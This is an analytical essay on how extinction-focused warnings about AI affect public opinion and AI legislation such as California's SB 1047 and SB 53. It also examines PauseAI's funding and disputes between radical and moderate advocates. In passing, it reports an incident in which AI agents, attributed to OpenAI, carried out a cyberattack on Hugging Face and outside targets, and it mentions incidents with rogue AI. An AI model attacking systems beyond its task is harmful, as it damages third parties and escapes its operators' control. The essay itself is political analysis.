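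The talk evidently did not put these newcomers off, but they had chosen to attend an event about a book with that title. The audience's median estimate was already 50% before Soares spoke, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. The study had no control group. Another 40 people completed only the first survey, and anyone who left early because they disliked the talk would be among them. Soares co-wrote both the book and the study. He and Kestin acknowledge the self-selection, and that people may have felt pressure to give a higher answer after hearing him. They did not ask whether anyone had begun to support a ban.

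### Willingness to act

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) aimed to find which messages would make Americans most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. It tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 people in October 2025. Participants saw four messages at a time and chose the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Extinction messages did worst overall, though they came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Extinction had also come last in Social Change Lab's British experiment.

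Trippenbach and colleagues, some of whom work for the Seismic Foundation, think the extinction theme came last in the message test because people become defensive when reminded of their own death. A line such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" may catch their attention and then make them dismiss it. The message test cannot show this, because when people have to rank messages, one theme must come last even if all of them are persuasive. The headlines in the Zurich experiments made people somewhat more worried, which would be surprising if they were dismissing the danger. People may simply believe the warning but care more about their jobs and children.

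Three messages are also a small sample of what an advocate could say on a theme. One unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the average for the whole mental health theme, and a different set of extinction messages might have scored better or worse. Jobs was the winning theme, but people in focus groups who cared deeply about jobs rarely connected the danger to politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain.

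### Regulation or a ban

Most Americans already support regulating AI, so advocates may not need to frighten them first. In the summer of 2026, the research firm Engagious found that focus group members supported six specific measures, whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. The measures included government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reporting and a "kill switch".

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June survey in which 1,007 likely American voters chose between pairs of policies for the most advanced AI.

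| Choice | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory safety standards or a ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |

The temporary ban on offer would have stopped companies from building AI more powerful than today's systems until research proved it safe. Most voters preferred this ban to no regulation, but two-thirds chose standards when that was an option. The AI Policy Institute found the same pattern with local data centers. A ban on them had 57% support when the alternative was a data center with no AI rules, and 38% when the alternative came with safety rules. A moderate proposal can evidently draw much support away from a ban, as critics of responsible scaling policies had feared.

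In the same survey, 82% of voters agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it. This is close to the prohibition on superintelligence that the Future of Life Institute demands, and it had about four times as much support as the ban in the table. Support may have been higher because voters only had to agree or disagree, without giving up an alternative. "Smarter than humans" may also sound further off than "more powerful than today's", so fewer people would have imagined losing anything.

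Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) describes the Future of Life Institute's poll of 2,000 American adults that autumn. According to the institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, 64% wanted an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe, and 73% favoured "slow, heavily regulated" development. These add up to 137%, so at least 37% must have supported both, although the two policies differ. Many people were probably expressing a general wish for caution. A smaller group, 30% of Americans, holds the more definite view that superhuman AI should never be developed, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. In September 2026, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) summed up its own poll as showing that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

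Campaigners for a ban and campaigners for testing rules can therefore each cite a majority. But the pollsters compared policies and did not test whether any message changed people's minds. Wilson tested this in a pilot study posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. After reading a three-minute explainer on superintelligence, 52% of participants became at least moderately more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 56% became at least moderately more supportive of federal regulation. So concern and support for regulation may well rise together, though an explainer is very different from a demand to shut everything down.

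### Trust in the messenger

Engagious also tested who could deliver the warning by having liberals and conservatives in focus groups rate a script moment by moment. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the July script used the worries of Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as a reason for people to worry. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

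In its August script, Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which AI agents had attacked outside targets. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. Dangers that had seemed like fearmongering in July now seemed plausible. The new script also admitted that the subject sounded like science fiction and dropped an argument that had done badly. Engagious gave no scores or group sizes in its summary. Still, the result fits Amodei's account of what changed his mind, and it suggests that advocates may gain more from describing a real incident than from citing a famous name or a high probability.

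Extreme demands can make a warning seem more sincere. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* is by a reader with a background in social science and national security who had thought the idea of extinction far-fetched and suspiciously convenient for AI executives. Yudkowsky and Soares's book left the reviewer unsure about extinction but convinced that the two were sincere, partly because they were "proposing something that threatens tech company profits". This gives some support to Soares's belief that small requests make a warning about extinction look fishy.

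The same reader was unimpressed by the proposed treaty. The reviewer wrote that asking for one after such a warning was like asking a homeowners' association for a stern resolution against a war between drug cartels. The reviewer also noticed that the book never mentions the Baruch Plan, a proposal for international control of atomic energy after the Second World War, which failed in circumstances much more favourable than today's. The extreme demand made the warning more credible to this reader but did not persuade them that a treaty would work. This is the view of one reader who followed Scott Alexander's blog, so it cannot represent the public's.

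### Polls, causes and votes

Americans were uneasy about AI by the autumn of 2026. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults conducted on 24–28 September. In that survey, 64% said AI was developing "too fast", 27% said "about right" and 8% said "too slow" (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). Among Democrats, 76% chose "too fast", as did 54% of Republicans.

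Most Americans already thought AI was advancing too quickly before Jacob Coxon's warning and the executives' call for a slowdown in September. The Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share at 63% in February. Subtracting one poll's figure from the other's would not measure the change since then, because Pew let people say they were not sure, and 16% did.

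People also had concerns about AI unrelated to extinction. Ortutay and Sanders interviewed a truck driver in Minnesota who worried mainly that self-driving trucks would take his job. In a survey of 1,330 adults early in 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 49% opposed new data centers in their area and that 41% of employed people worried about losing work to AI.

*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University Poll published on 30 September, included a question about extinction itself, which is closer to the advocates' message. It found that 73% were concerned about a potential threat from AI to human survival, and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. People were much more worried about other people using AI to do harm. "Concerned" can mean anything from mild unease to dread, and asking about human survival introduces the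 idea to people who might not have thought of it.

To avoid suggesting AI as an answer, the Existential Risk Observatory asks people to list three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years, then counts those who name AI. About 7% of Americans did so in an early survey. The share rose to 24% in the Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, and later reached 34%. This is a large change, even with samples of about 300 people recruited online. The Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* tentatively attributes the latest rise to faster AI progress and a summer of incidents with rogue AI. Advocates' warnings presumably helped too, but nobody has separated their effect from that of other news.

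In January 2023, before the pause letter and the TIME article, a Monmouth University poll found that 55% of Americans favoured regulating AI through an agency like the one that approves medicines. Rethink Priorities asked a very similar question in April, about two weeks after the TIME article, and estimated support at 70%. The warnings may have caused some of that increase, but the spread of ChatGPT or differences between the two polls may also have contributed.

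Believing that AI is likely to cause human extinction also seems to have little effect on which issues voters care about most. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026), 27% thought extinction from AI was likely. Only 6% of all voters put AI among their two most important issues, and 25% thought extinction likely but did not rank AI that highly. About 2% therefore did both, which is roughly one in fourteen of those who expected extinction, compared with about one in eighteen of all other voters. This comparison is rough because the poll figures are rounded.

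Voters who care about AI may not know which party to choose. In the AP-NORC survey, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% thought neither party could do a good job.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies tested the effect that moderates fear and some radicals hope for, a change in support for a moderate bill after people hear a maximalist. Nor did any compare a warning of a 10% risk with a warning of a 99% risk. Researchers could do both at once by randomly assigning people to one of six groups:

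| Group | Chance of catastrophe in the message | What the speaker demands |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None (an article on another subject) | Nothing |
| 2 | 10% | Independent safety testing |
| 3 | 10% | An international ban, enforced by airstrikes if necessary |
| 4 | 99% | Independent safety testing |
| 5 | 99% | The same ban |
| 6 | 99% | The same ban, after which an opponent claims that the speaker's donors also fund the bill's supporters |

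Everyone would then read the same description of a bill, supported by a different organisation, that would require AI companies to test their models and report incidents. They would rate the bill, their own concern about AI and their trust in the bill's supporters. The researchers could also offer to send a message to each person's representative, since that takes more commitment than ticking a box. They should repeat the questions two weeks later, when people may remember the airstrikes but not who proposed them.

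If 65% of people would support the bill anyway, the researchers would need about 1,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of five percentage points. The six groups would total about 8,400 people, fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited.

If Anton Leicht is right, support for the bill would be lower in group 6 than in group 1, because people would blame the bill's supporters for the radical's demands. If radicals make moderates look reasonable, support should be higher in group 5 than in group 1. Comparing groups 3 and 5 would show whether the stated probability affects support, and comparing groups 4 and 5 would show whether the demand does. If support were nearly the same in every group, advocates would have much less reason to soften or sharpen their views for the public's sake, though they would still have to consider how officials react.

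## Whether extreme messages helped or hurt AI legislation

No experiment has tested how an extreme message affects support for a moderate bill, but hearings, letters and newsletters record the arguments opponents have made against real bills. If extreme statements did serious damage, opponents would probably have quoted them, and undecided legislators would have asked about them. This record is inconclusive, though, because lobbyists may say things in private that they leave out of letters.

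### The 2023 executive order and the British summit

Yudkowsky's TIME article appeared in March 2023, and moderates had two of their biggest successes that autumn. In October President Biden signed an executive order that made companies report very large training runs to the government. In November Britain held an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park and announced what became its AI Security Institute. Other countries then set up similar institutes, as Transformer describes. Advocates won these measures mostly by working directly with policymakers and asking for testing and transparency.

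The article evidently had not made officials unwilling to listen to people who worried about AI. Officials might have done more without it, but ChatGPT had made AI an urgent subject for governments anyway, and that probably mattered more than anything Yudkowsky wrote.

Opponents later described the order as the work of extremists. Pirate Wires' *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047* blames "doomer thought" for the order's reporting thresholds, and complains that legislators turned to doomer-led groups because nobody else had shown up. The groups it names are policy and research organisations such as the Center for AI Safety, so the label was also applied to advocates who worked within the policy process. When President Trump rescinded the order, he also cancelled dozens of Biden's others, so he would probably have disliked it whatever Yudkowsky had said.

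### What SB 1047 asked for

California state senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The Center for AI Safety co-sponsored it with the youth group Encode and a progressive nonprofit. The bill covered AI models that cost at least $100 million to train. Before training or releasing one, a developer would have had to check whether it could cause catastrophic harm, such as by enabling a mass-casualty weapon or causing more than $500 million of damage, and take steps to reduce the risk. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers would also have had to send their safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to switch off models they controlled.

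Mowshowitz summarised most of this in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* as "have a policy at all, tell us what it is and then follow it." The tests would not have cost much by the industry's standards. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and took no position on the bill, told legislators that such testing took a few weeks. He estimated that it cost hundreds of thousands of dollars to a few million, or a few percent of a $100 million training run.

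Supporters presented the bill as modest. In the June hearing transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024), Wiener repeatedly called it "light touch" and said the large companies had already promised to do what it required. Another supporter spoke of AI knocking out California's electricity grid or causing a pandemic. The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) reported that Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, argued that companies competing for market share could not be trusted to "grade their own homework".

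Wiener also used stronger demands to make his own look reasonable. He told the committee that people had pressed him to require a government licence for powerful models, to make developers liable even when they had acted carefully, and to let private citizens sue under the bill. He had refused all three. Advocates of a radical flank hope for this kind of contrast, although the people he turned down wanted tougher regulation, not airstrikes. But Joe Patterson, the committee's Republican vice chair, replied that nobody else had described the bill to him as light touch, though he did not think its aims were crazy.

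Some supporters of SB 1047 distanced the bill from Yudkowsky. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson told readers they did not need to be "a Yudkowskyan doomer" to support it (Aaronson, in *In Support of SB 1047*). He also thought that anyone serious about a problem should accept a useful step now rather than hold out for a perfect solution.

### How opponents attacked it

Wiener had expected people to start yelling at him. In February, almost a year after the TIME article, he said they had not and that he had received a lot of positive feedback, according to Semafor's *The brewing storm over California's AI bill*. The state Senate first passed the bill 32 to 1. Opposition grew over the following months, and one of the bill's co-sponsors told Fortune (2024) that he had not expected such a massive counter-offensive.

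A technology industry association sent an early opposition letter in March (Chamber of Progress' *CA SB 1047 AI Safety Bill OPPOSE* (2024)). The association complained that developers would have to write "speculative fiction about imagined threats of machines run amok". It also claimed that one provision would halt the development of large models, and that this seemed to be the "transparent aim". It was accusing Wiener of secretly wanting the halt that Yudkowsky had openly demanded, but it did not mention Yudkowsky or quote anyone who wanted one.

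The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz sent Wiener a 14-page letter of objections in August. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued that the bill would burden startups, expose developers to perjury charges over uncertain predictions, discourage them from sharing their models, and violate the Constitution by interfering with trade between states. The letter does not mention doomers or airstrikes. In *Lies and deception*, the journalist Garrison Lovely argued that the firm's wider campaign rested on two false claims, neither about extremism: that developers would have to prove their models could not possibly be misused, and that a shutdown rule would destroy open-source AI.

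Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, addressed extinction more directly in a letter. She wrote that the bill seemed "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" and neglected present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes (House Science Committee Democrats (2024)). An industry coalition similarly called the harms "theoretical" in NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) and cited research finding that language models pose no existential threat.

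These opponents rejected the claim that the danger was real. They could have made the same argument if Yudkowsky had never published anything, because critics of any bill aimed at a catastrophe that has not happened can call the danger hypothetical. His article might have made the subject sound more like science fiction to them, but decades of novels and films had already done that.

The "doomer" charge was more common in newsletters. *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill* attacked "unscientific Doomer billionaires" who paid the salaries of the Center for AI Safety's staff and believed in "human extinction". Even here, the evidence of extremism was the belief that AI could cause extinction, which the center had stated publicly in 2023, and not a call for bombing. To escape this accusation, the center's staff would have had to stop saying what they thought the danger was, and disowning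 Yudkowsky would not have been enough.

The best-documented use of the airstrike line came a year later, in a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book that was not about a bill. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, published in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, quotes their proposal to destroy rogue data centers and calls their plan "astoundingly casual authoritarianism". The reviewer conceded that few people publicly endorsed Yudkowsky's most extreme proposals, but thought his rhetoric had "shaped the debate" and objected that it had made people more willing to give governments power over AI. If the reviewer is right, extreme rhetoric helped the cause of regulation.

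### The veto

The legislature passed the final bill by 49 votes to 15 in the Assembly and 29 to 9 in the Senate. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost, when small specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also thought it imposed strict standards on harmless uses of large models, and wanted any rules to be based on evidence about how AI was developing. He did not mention doomers or extinction. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and rejected the claim that there was no problem to solve.

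Many of the bill's supporters did not believe Newsom. *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, an account based partly on anonymous supporters, points out that opponents had wanted guarantees that the bill would not cover small models. It argues that Newsom was repaying wealthy friends. The investor Ron Conway, one of his biggest donors, had given $200,000 to help him survive a recall vote in 2021 and had apparently lobbied against SB 1047. Reid Hoffman and Garry Tan, two other influential figures in Silicon Valley, also opposed the bill, as did Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House. But the account found broad public support for it.

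Lobbying explains the timing of Newsom's veto better than extreme rhetoric does, though nobody outside his office can say how much the donors mattered. Yudkowsky's views were as well known when the Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 as when Newsom vetoed it. Between the vote and the veto, some of the richest companies and investors in California mobilised against the bill.

### Would a milder or a blunter bill have done better?

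Soares had advised the drafters to make the bill explicitly about extinction and include rules strong enough to prevent it. After the veto, a friend of his among the drafters decided that this advice had been dead wrong and that a slightly weaker bill might have become law. Soares drew the opposite lesson in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. He thought politicians had never understood that the bill was about extinction. As evidence he quoted Senator Ted Cruz, who worried that regulation would put America behind China, and J.D. Vance, who worried that it would protect big companies from new competitors. Both seemed to him to be talking about AI as an ordinary industry.

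Soares admits that he and his friend each found a way to fit the facts to what they already believed. But the record supports a slightly firmer conclusion than that their views are equally well supported.

Neither Cruz nor Vance could vote on SB 1047, and the California legislators who could had good reason to connect the bill with extinction. The official analysis for the June hearing, California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), opens with a letter in which AI company employees warn of a loss of control "potentially resulting in human extinction". Lofgren and the industry coalition also saw the connection and objected to it. Soares could still argue that the warning was hard to believe because the bill required so little, but that is a different claim and harder to check.

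A sceptic commenting on Soares's post could not see who would have switched to supporting the bill if it had been stronger, and said the companies and investors who had lobbied against it certainly wouldn't have. Soares replied that he had no firm view on whether a blunter bill would have been more likely to pass. He recalled telling the drafters that his version would be less likely to pass but would do more for the public debate, though he warned that this might be hindsight.

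Soares and his friend disagree partly about what a bill is for. His friend wanted a law, while Soares also wanted the bill to convey how bad the situation was. He thinks SB 1047 gave the false impression that companies could more or less deal with the danger by filing annual safety reports, and he suspects it also turned Cruz, Vance, Newsom and Pelosi further against regulation. The sceptic thought the bill would have reduced the risk of an AI takeover, though it fell far short of what was needed. Wiener was also more positive about its effect on debate, and in an interview with Zeff, *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*, he credited his bills with raising the issue nationally and abroad.

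The drafter's view has a problem too, because Wiener had already weakened the bill several times. In June he agreed that developers would only have to consider the state's safety guidance, not follow it. Later amendments reduced the criminal penalties and required developers to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe. These concessions helped win over Anthropic, which had told Wiener it could not support the bill without changes, KQED reported. They did not satisfy the main opponents. *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill* compared the amended version to nuking Silicon Valley twice instead of three times. Senate votes against the bill also rose from one to nine as it became milder.

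### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Dean Ball, a policy writer who had opposed SB 1047, suggested after the veto that its supporters break the bill into smaller pieces, such as transparency rules and whistleblower protections. He feared, in *What Comes After SB 1047?*, that they would instead join unions and other critics of technology in a much broader campaign against AI. Some supporters were threatening to do so, and warned that the industry had rejected the best offer it would ever get.

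Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was close to what Ball had suggested. It required the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protected employees who raised concerns. It dropped the shutdown requirement and the liability rules that had caused trouble. According to the California State Senate, the bill turned companies' voluntary commitments into law and drew on the work of an expert group that Newsom convened after his veto. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

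The best evidence for the drafter's reading is that the same senator sent Newsom a less demanding bill, SB 53, a year later, and Newsom signed it. His signature also casts doubt on his explanation for the earlier veto, because SB 53 still defined the models it covered by the computing power used to train them. But between the two bills Newsom also received an expert report he had commissioned, so the milder content cannot fully explain why he signed.

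SB 53 is some evidence against the view that extreme messages hurt moderate bills. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out on 16 September, after the legislature had passed SB 53 and while Newsom was deciding whether to sign it. He signed it despite the book's national promotion. The book came out too late to have helped the bill pass the legislature.

New York's RAISE Act also required large developers to have safety plans and report incidents. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. Leading the Future, a network of political campaign funds, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million, some of it from Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, as Transformer reported. It chose the act's sponsor, Alex Bores, who was running for Congress, as its first target.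 Opponents didn't have to mistake his transparency law for a ban to think it was worth spending money to fight.

### The moratorium on state AI laws

In 2025 Republicans in Congress added a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation to a budget bill. Safety advocates were only defending the states' power to pass laws. On 1 July the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1.

Leicht considers this one of the field's few recent victories, and he thinks it depended on who voiced the opposition. Senators heard it mainly from figures on the populist right, such as Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn. It looked like a genuine popular revolt, and supporters of the moratorium had no good answer to it. In a footnote, Leicht adds that they could not dismiss it as the work of safety groups, because PauseAI's contribution was tiny compared with Bannon's.

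He is probably right that Bannon and Blackburn mattered more than PauseAI, but the vote is a poor measure of how persuasive anyone was. Even Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to lose. Other opponents had reasons that didn't depend on a view about superintelligence. Seventeen Republican governors had objected to the moratorium, as had attorneys general from both parties, who had an obvious interest in keeping their own powers. Blackburn was worried about children and about musicians in her home state of Tennessee.

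Leicht's warning that a visible safety movement would have weakened the opposition is also a prediction about something that did not happen. The coalition defeated the moratorium without safety radicals at the front of it, but that doesn't show it would have lost with them there. Bannon was not put off by extreme warnings, and he later praised Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

### The backlash of 2026

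By 2026 Congress had both strict and mild AI proposals, including Sanders's bills to halt data center construction and ban superintelligence. Anthropic circulated a much milder draft, which Politico published in October. The Next Web reported that safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under Anthropic's draft, the government could block a model only after showing a court that the model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe.

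Amodei's late November proposals would give the government more power than that, though far less than a ban would. David Sacks called them "regulatory capture", according to Axios. This accuses Amodei of self-interest, which is almost the opposite of calling him a doomer. The accusation would be just as effective if everyone in AI safety spoke calmly about modest risks. Opponents of SB 1047 had also called it regulatory capture, even though OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill.

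The doomer charge became common again that autumn. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, an article for Model Republic, Johnston (2026) collected more than 10,000 tweets and sorted them into nine lines of attack, including calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left" and criticising METR. All nine had been around for some time, but each became much more common immediately after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and Amodei first called for a slowdown.

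Johnston traced much of this activity to accounts connected with the AI industry, its political groups and the White House, including accounts linked to Andreessen Horowitz and Leading the Future. The White House shared a Pentagon account's call for "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Trump dismissed fears of AI taking over the world as "a HOAX". Johnston concluded that the critics were running the kind of organised influence campaign they accused safety groups of running.

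Johnston is not a neutral observer, because he founded The Midas Project, a watchdog that campaigns against AI companies' conduct. He also chose which accounts to study by searching for ones that were promoting the backlash, so he can show that industry figures took part but not what share of all the criticism came from them. He found prominent critics with no known industry ties, including some on the left who think talk of extinction is hype. And people with money at stake may sincerely believe that AI is safe.

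After Coxon warned that AI could kill everyone, attacks surged, which is what moderates fear. But the warning was also followed by weeks of serious press coverage and calls from legislators for regulation. Johnston cites polling by Blue Rose Research in which AI gained more public attention in one week than in the previous year. An alarming message can strengthen both sides at once, so judging whether it worked requires counting both the attacks and the attention.

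### What an attack can prove

Moderates who blame radicals for these attacks have little evidence that they would otherwise have escaped them. Wiener avoided talk of superintelligence, turned down stronger proposals and repeatedly weakened his bill, and opponents still accused him of trying to halt AI. Bores sponsored a disclosure law, and a fund worth more than $100 million targeted him. Companies that expect a law to cost them money will oppose it with whatever argument is available.

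Showing that radicals caused moderates to lose a law would require different evidence. A legislator might say that Yudkowsky's article changed their vote, or support for a bill might fall just after an extreme statement and before lobbying began. Private messages between lobbyists and the governor's office might show that the line about airstrikes had persuaded someone who was undecided. No such evidence has emerged about SB 1047, the moderates' biggest loss.

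There is also little evidence that the radicals helped. At least one legislator was unimpressed when Wiener contrasted his bill with tougher proposals, and nobody has identified a vote that Yudkowsky's demands won for a milder bill. The clearest pattern in California is that the governor vetoed a bill with shutdown and liability rules and signed one without them, while the most extreme voices kept saying much the same thing.

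## What distancing cost the coalition

Opponents attacked moderate AI bills regardless of what radicals said, so moderates may have gained less than they hoped by keeping their distance. Any harm fell on other people who feared AI. Groups calling for a pause lacked money and public support, and some colleagues stopped trusting each other. Distancing did not cause all of this, because people often had other reasons for refusing to work together.

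### Money

In mid-2026, da Rui and Fournes of PauseAI announced that the organisation had enough money to last until October. It had run on less than $600,000 since 2023 while building groups in more than 15 countries. They said PauseAI needed $300,000 a year to survive and about $1 million to grow as planned. A more ambitious plan, with paid campaigns and a much larger staff, would cost $3.5 million a year.

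Moderate research groups had far more money than PauseAI. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research was running on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which would pay for PauseAI's most ambitious plan for about ten years. Researchers cost more than volunteers, so the gap does not prove that the funder was avoiding protesters. But Vael Gates, founder of the campaign group Humans in Control, thinks donors neglect grassroots work in general. *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (Gates, 2026) calls such groups "very underfunded" compared with the rest of the field and warns that they may miss opportunities for lack of money.

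None of the large funders seems to have said publicly that it turned PauseAI down to protect its own reputation. Anton Leicht had urged funders to keep clear of movement-building for roughly that reason, but his advice does not show why any of them refused. People who discussed PauseAI's appeal on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum gave several reasons for hesitating:

- One thought PauseAI's strategy was close to the best available, but had not donated because it does not operate in the United States or China, where companies are building the most advanced AI.
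- An AI policy advocate refused to give while PauseAI shared a name with PauseAI US, whose leader, Holly Elmore, the advocate accused of vicious personal attacks.
- Another passed on a worry from a private group chat that more skilled politicians would take over any movement PauseAI built. The example was the Interstate Commerce Commission, which the American government set up to restrain railway companies and which the railways may have ended up using against their competitors.

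Only the complaint about the shared name concerns reputation, and it was mostly about how Elmore treated people.

Fournes also said that ControlAI's budget was about ten times PauseAI's. ControlAI also campaigns against superintelligence, so some donors will evidently fund a radical demand. They may prefer ControlAI's briefings and videos to volunteers with placards because they expect better results or because they find protests embarrassing, though these motives are hard to separate, even for the donors themselves.

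Donors may also have a financial interest in AI. Austin Chen suspected in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) that Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, two of the largest donors, were "pretty leveraged into AI". Stan reported that the next wave of money, estimated at $40 billion a year, depended on two AI companies going public. A halt to AI development would presumably shrink these fortunes. Chen was asking how a crash would affect safety funding, though, and did not accuse anyone of protecting investments. Coefficient Giving also funds Redwood, which investigated the cyberattack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, so it does not shield AI companies from scrutiny.

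It is unclear how PauseAI got through October. When Gates appealed for grassroots funding on 25 November, PauseAI still needed money within "weeks, not months".

No one can say what more money would have achieved, either. Da Rui and Fournes recalled a member of the European Parliament who agreed with PauseAI but said she could not act without public support. They think only an organised movement can supply that support. When a commenter objected, Fournes conceded that it would be too strong to say officials never act without public support.

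Other donors preferred to support political funds that favour AI safety. Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that these funds had become a major force in the American elections by October 2026. Leading the Future, the industry-backed fund, had received no new donations in the previous quarter. A clear separation from protest groups may have reassured some of the safety funds' donors, but voters' wish for AI regulation is a simpler explanation for the funds' success, and PauseAI might have helped strengthen that wish.

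### Endorsement

In 2025 a computer science student asked on LessWrong why so many people who wanted to slow AI down did not publicly support PauseAI. The student pointed out that even Yudkowsky and the Future of Life Institute were not telling people to support it. The student thought that either they should, or the idea of a pause was more popular than PauseAI itself and someone should fix that.

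Some people answered that they disagreed with the demand to stop AI. One thought a pause would require the Trump administration to negotiate away America's main economic advantage. This commenter also expected that if governments stopped only private companies, secret military projects would take the lead within about three years, and no treaty could stop them after that. A supporter of a halt replied that they would be overjoyed to see AI research go underground. They argued that each discovery builds on earlier ones, so small teams that could not publish or raise money would progress much more slowly. Both could be right, since secret research might be slower but also harder to make safe.

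Another answer, from one commenter, was that PauseAI's proposals were careless. On its website, PauseAI called for government approval of training runs for models above a certain size, such as one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which the commenter could train personally. PauseAI also wanted to prohibit models expected to score above 86% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, unless their developers could guarantee safety. Many models already scored higher and had done no harm. The commenter also thought PauseAI's list of AI risks exaggerated some of them, or included everything bad that anyone had said about AI.

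The student replied that the website was probably out of date, and that PauseAI really wanted to keep existing AI and regulate anything stronger. The student also thought the list of risks led readers gradually from familiar dangers to extinction. This is a fair defence of the list but not of the thresholds, because a group asking governments to write a limit into law should notice when existing products have passed it.

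A donor to PauseAI US who had read a lot of research on protest doubted that a few weak claims on a website would make protests backfire. A critic replied that people might refuse on principle to endorse inaccurate claims, whatever the effect on the public, and that some might feel an instinctive "yuck".

The donor similarly admitted that machine learning research and long policy reports feel high-status while protests feel low-status, and wrote, "I feel kind of silly about supporting PauseAI." The donor defended the group in public anyway, but suspected that many others kept quiet for this reason.

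Another person gave a more strategic reason for keeping quiet. Opponents could quote anyone who had supported a pause, they said, and demanding one might "get you thrown out of the room" when officials were ready to discuss reporting rules. They were still glad PauseAI existed, in case a disaster made its demand popular. A critic replied that advocates could call a pause the best solution while admitting that it was not yet politically possible. The critic thought people who called a pause a bad idea even in theory were narrowing the range of policies open to discussion.

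PauseAI's supporters also asked what the respectable alternative was. One, who had reviewed many organisations' policy proposals before deciding where to donate, challenged others to name a proposal from an AI company or an Open Philanthropy grantee that would stop unsafe AI development. Someone suggested SB 1047, then agreed that even that would not have been enough. The challenge is effective against anyone who claims that moderate laws would solve the problem, but less so against the many moderates who describe such laws as a first step.

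These refusals are a cost of distancing only when people agree with PauseAI but stay silent out of embarrassment. People who think a pause would fail, or who cannot vouch for a group's claims, have no duty to endorse the group. A forum discussion cannot show how many people stay silent out of embarrassment, although the donor's confession suggests that some do. One commenter pointed out that any organisation will be less popular than its cause, because it has to choose tactics and words, and each choice puts some people off.

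### Accusations of cowardice and carelessness

Radicals often accuse moderates of hiding what they believe or of serving the AI companies. In November 2026, *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) made the second accusation against the whole effective altruism movement, arguing that it had grown too close to AI companies and was too willing to hand the future to AI. Critics can point to people like Joe Carlsmith, whose 5% risk estimate Yudkowsky had criticised. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), he explained that he was leaving Open Philanthropy, the field's main funder, to help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude. His move shows how closely the two organisations' circles overlap, but it doesn't show that his earlier estimate was insincere.

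Elmore made such accusations more personally. The policy advocate who would not fund PauseAI said Elmore had repeatedly attacked people who worked with or near AI companies, had promised to be "merciless", and had compared the advocate to a supporter of slavery. According to the advocate, even Yudkowsky had objected to Elmore's treatment of one Anthropic employee. Many people had tried to explain to PauseAI US that these attacks made the group hard to work with.

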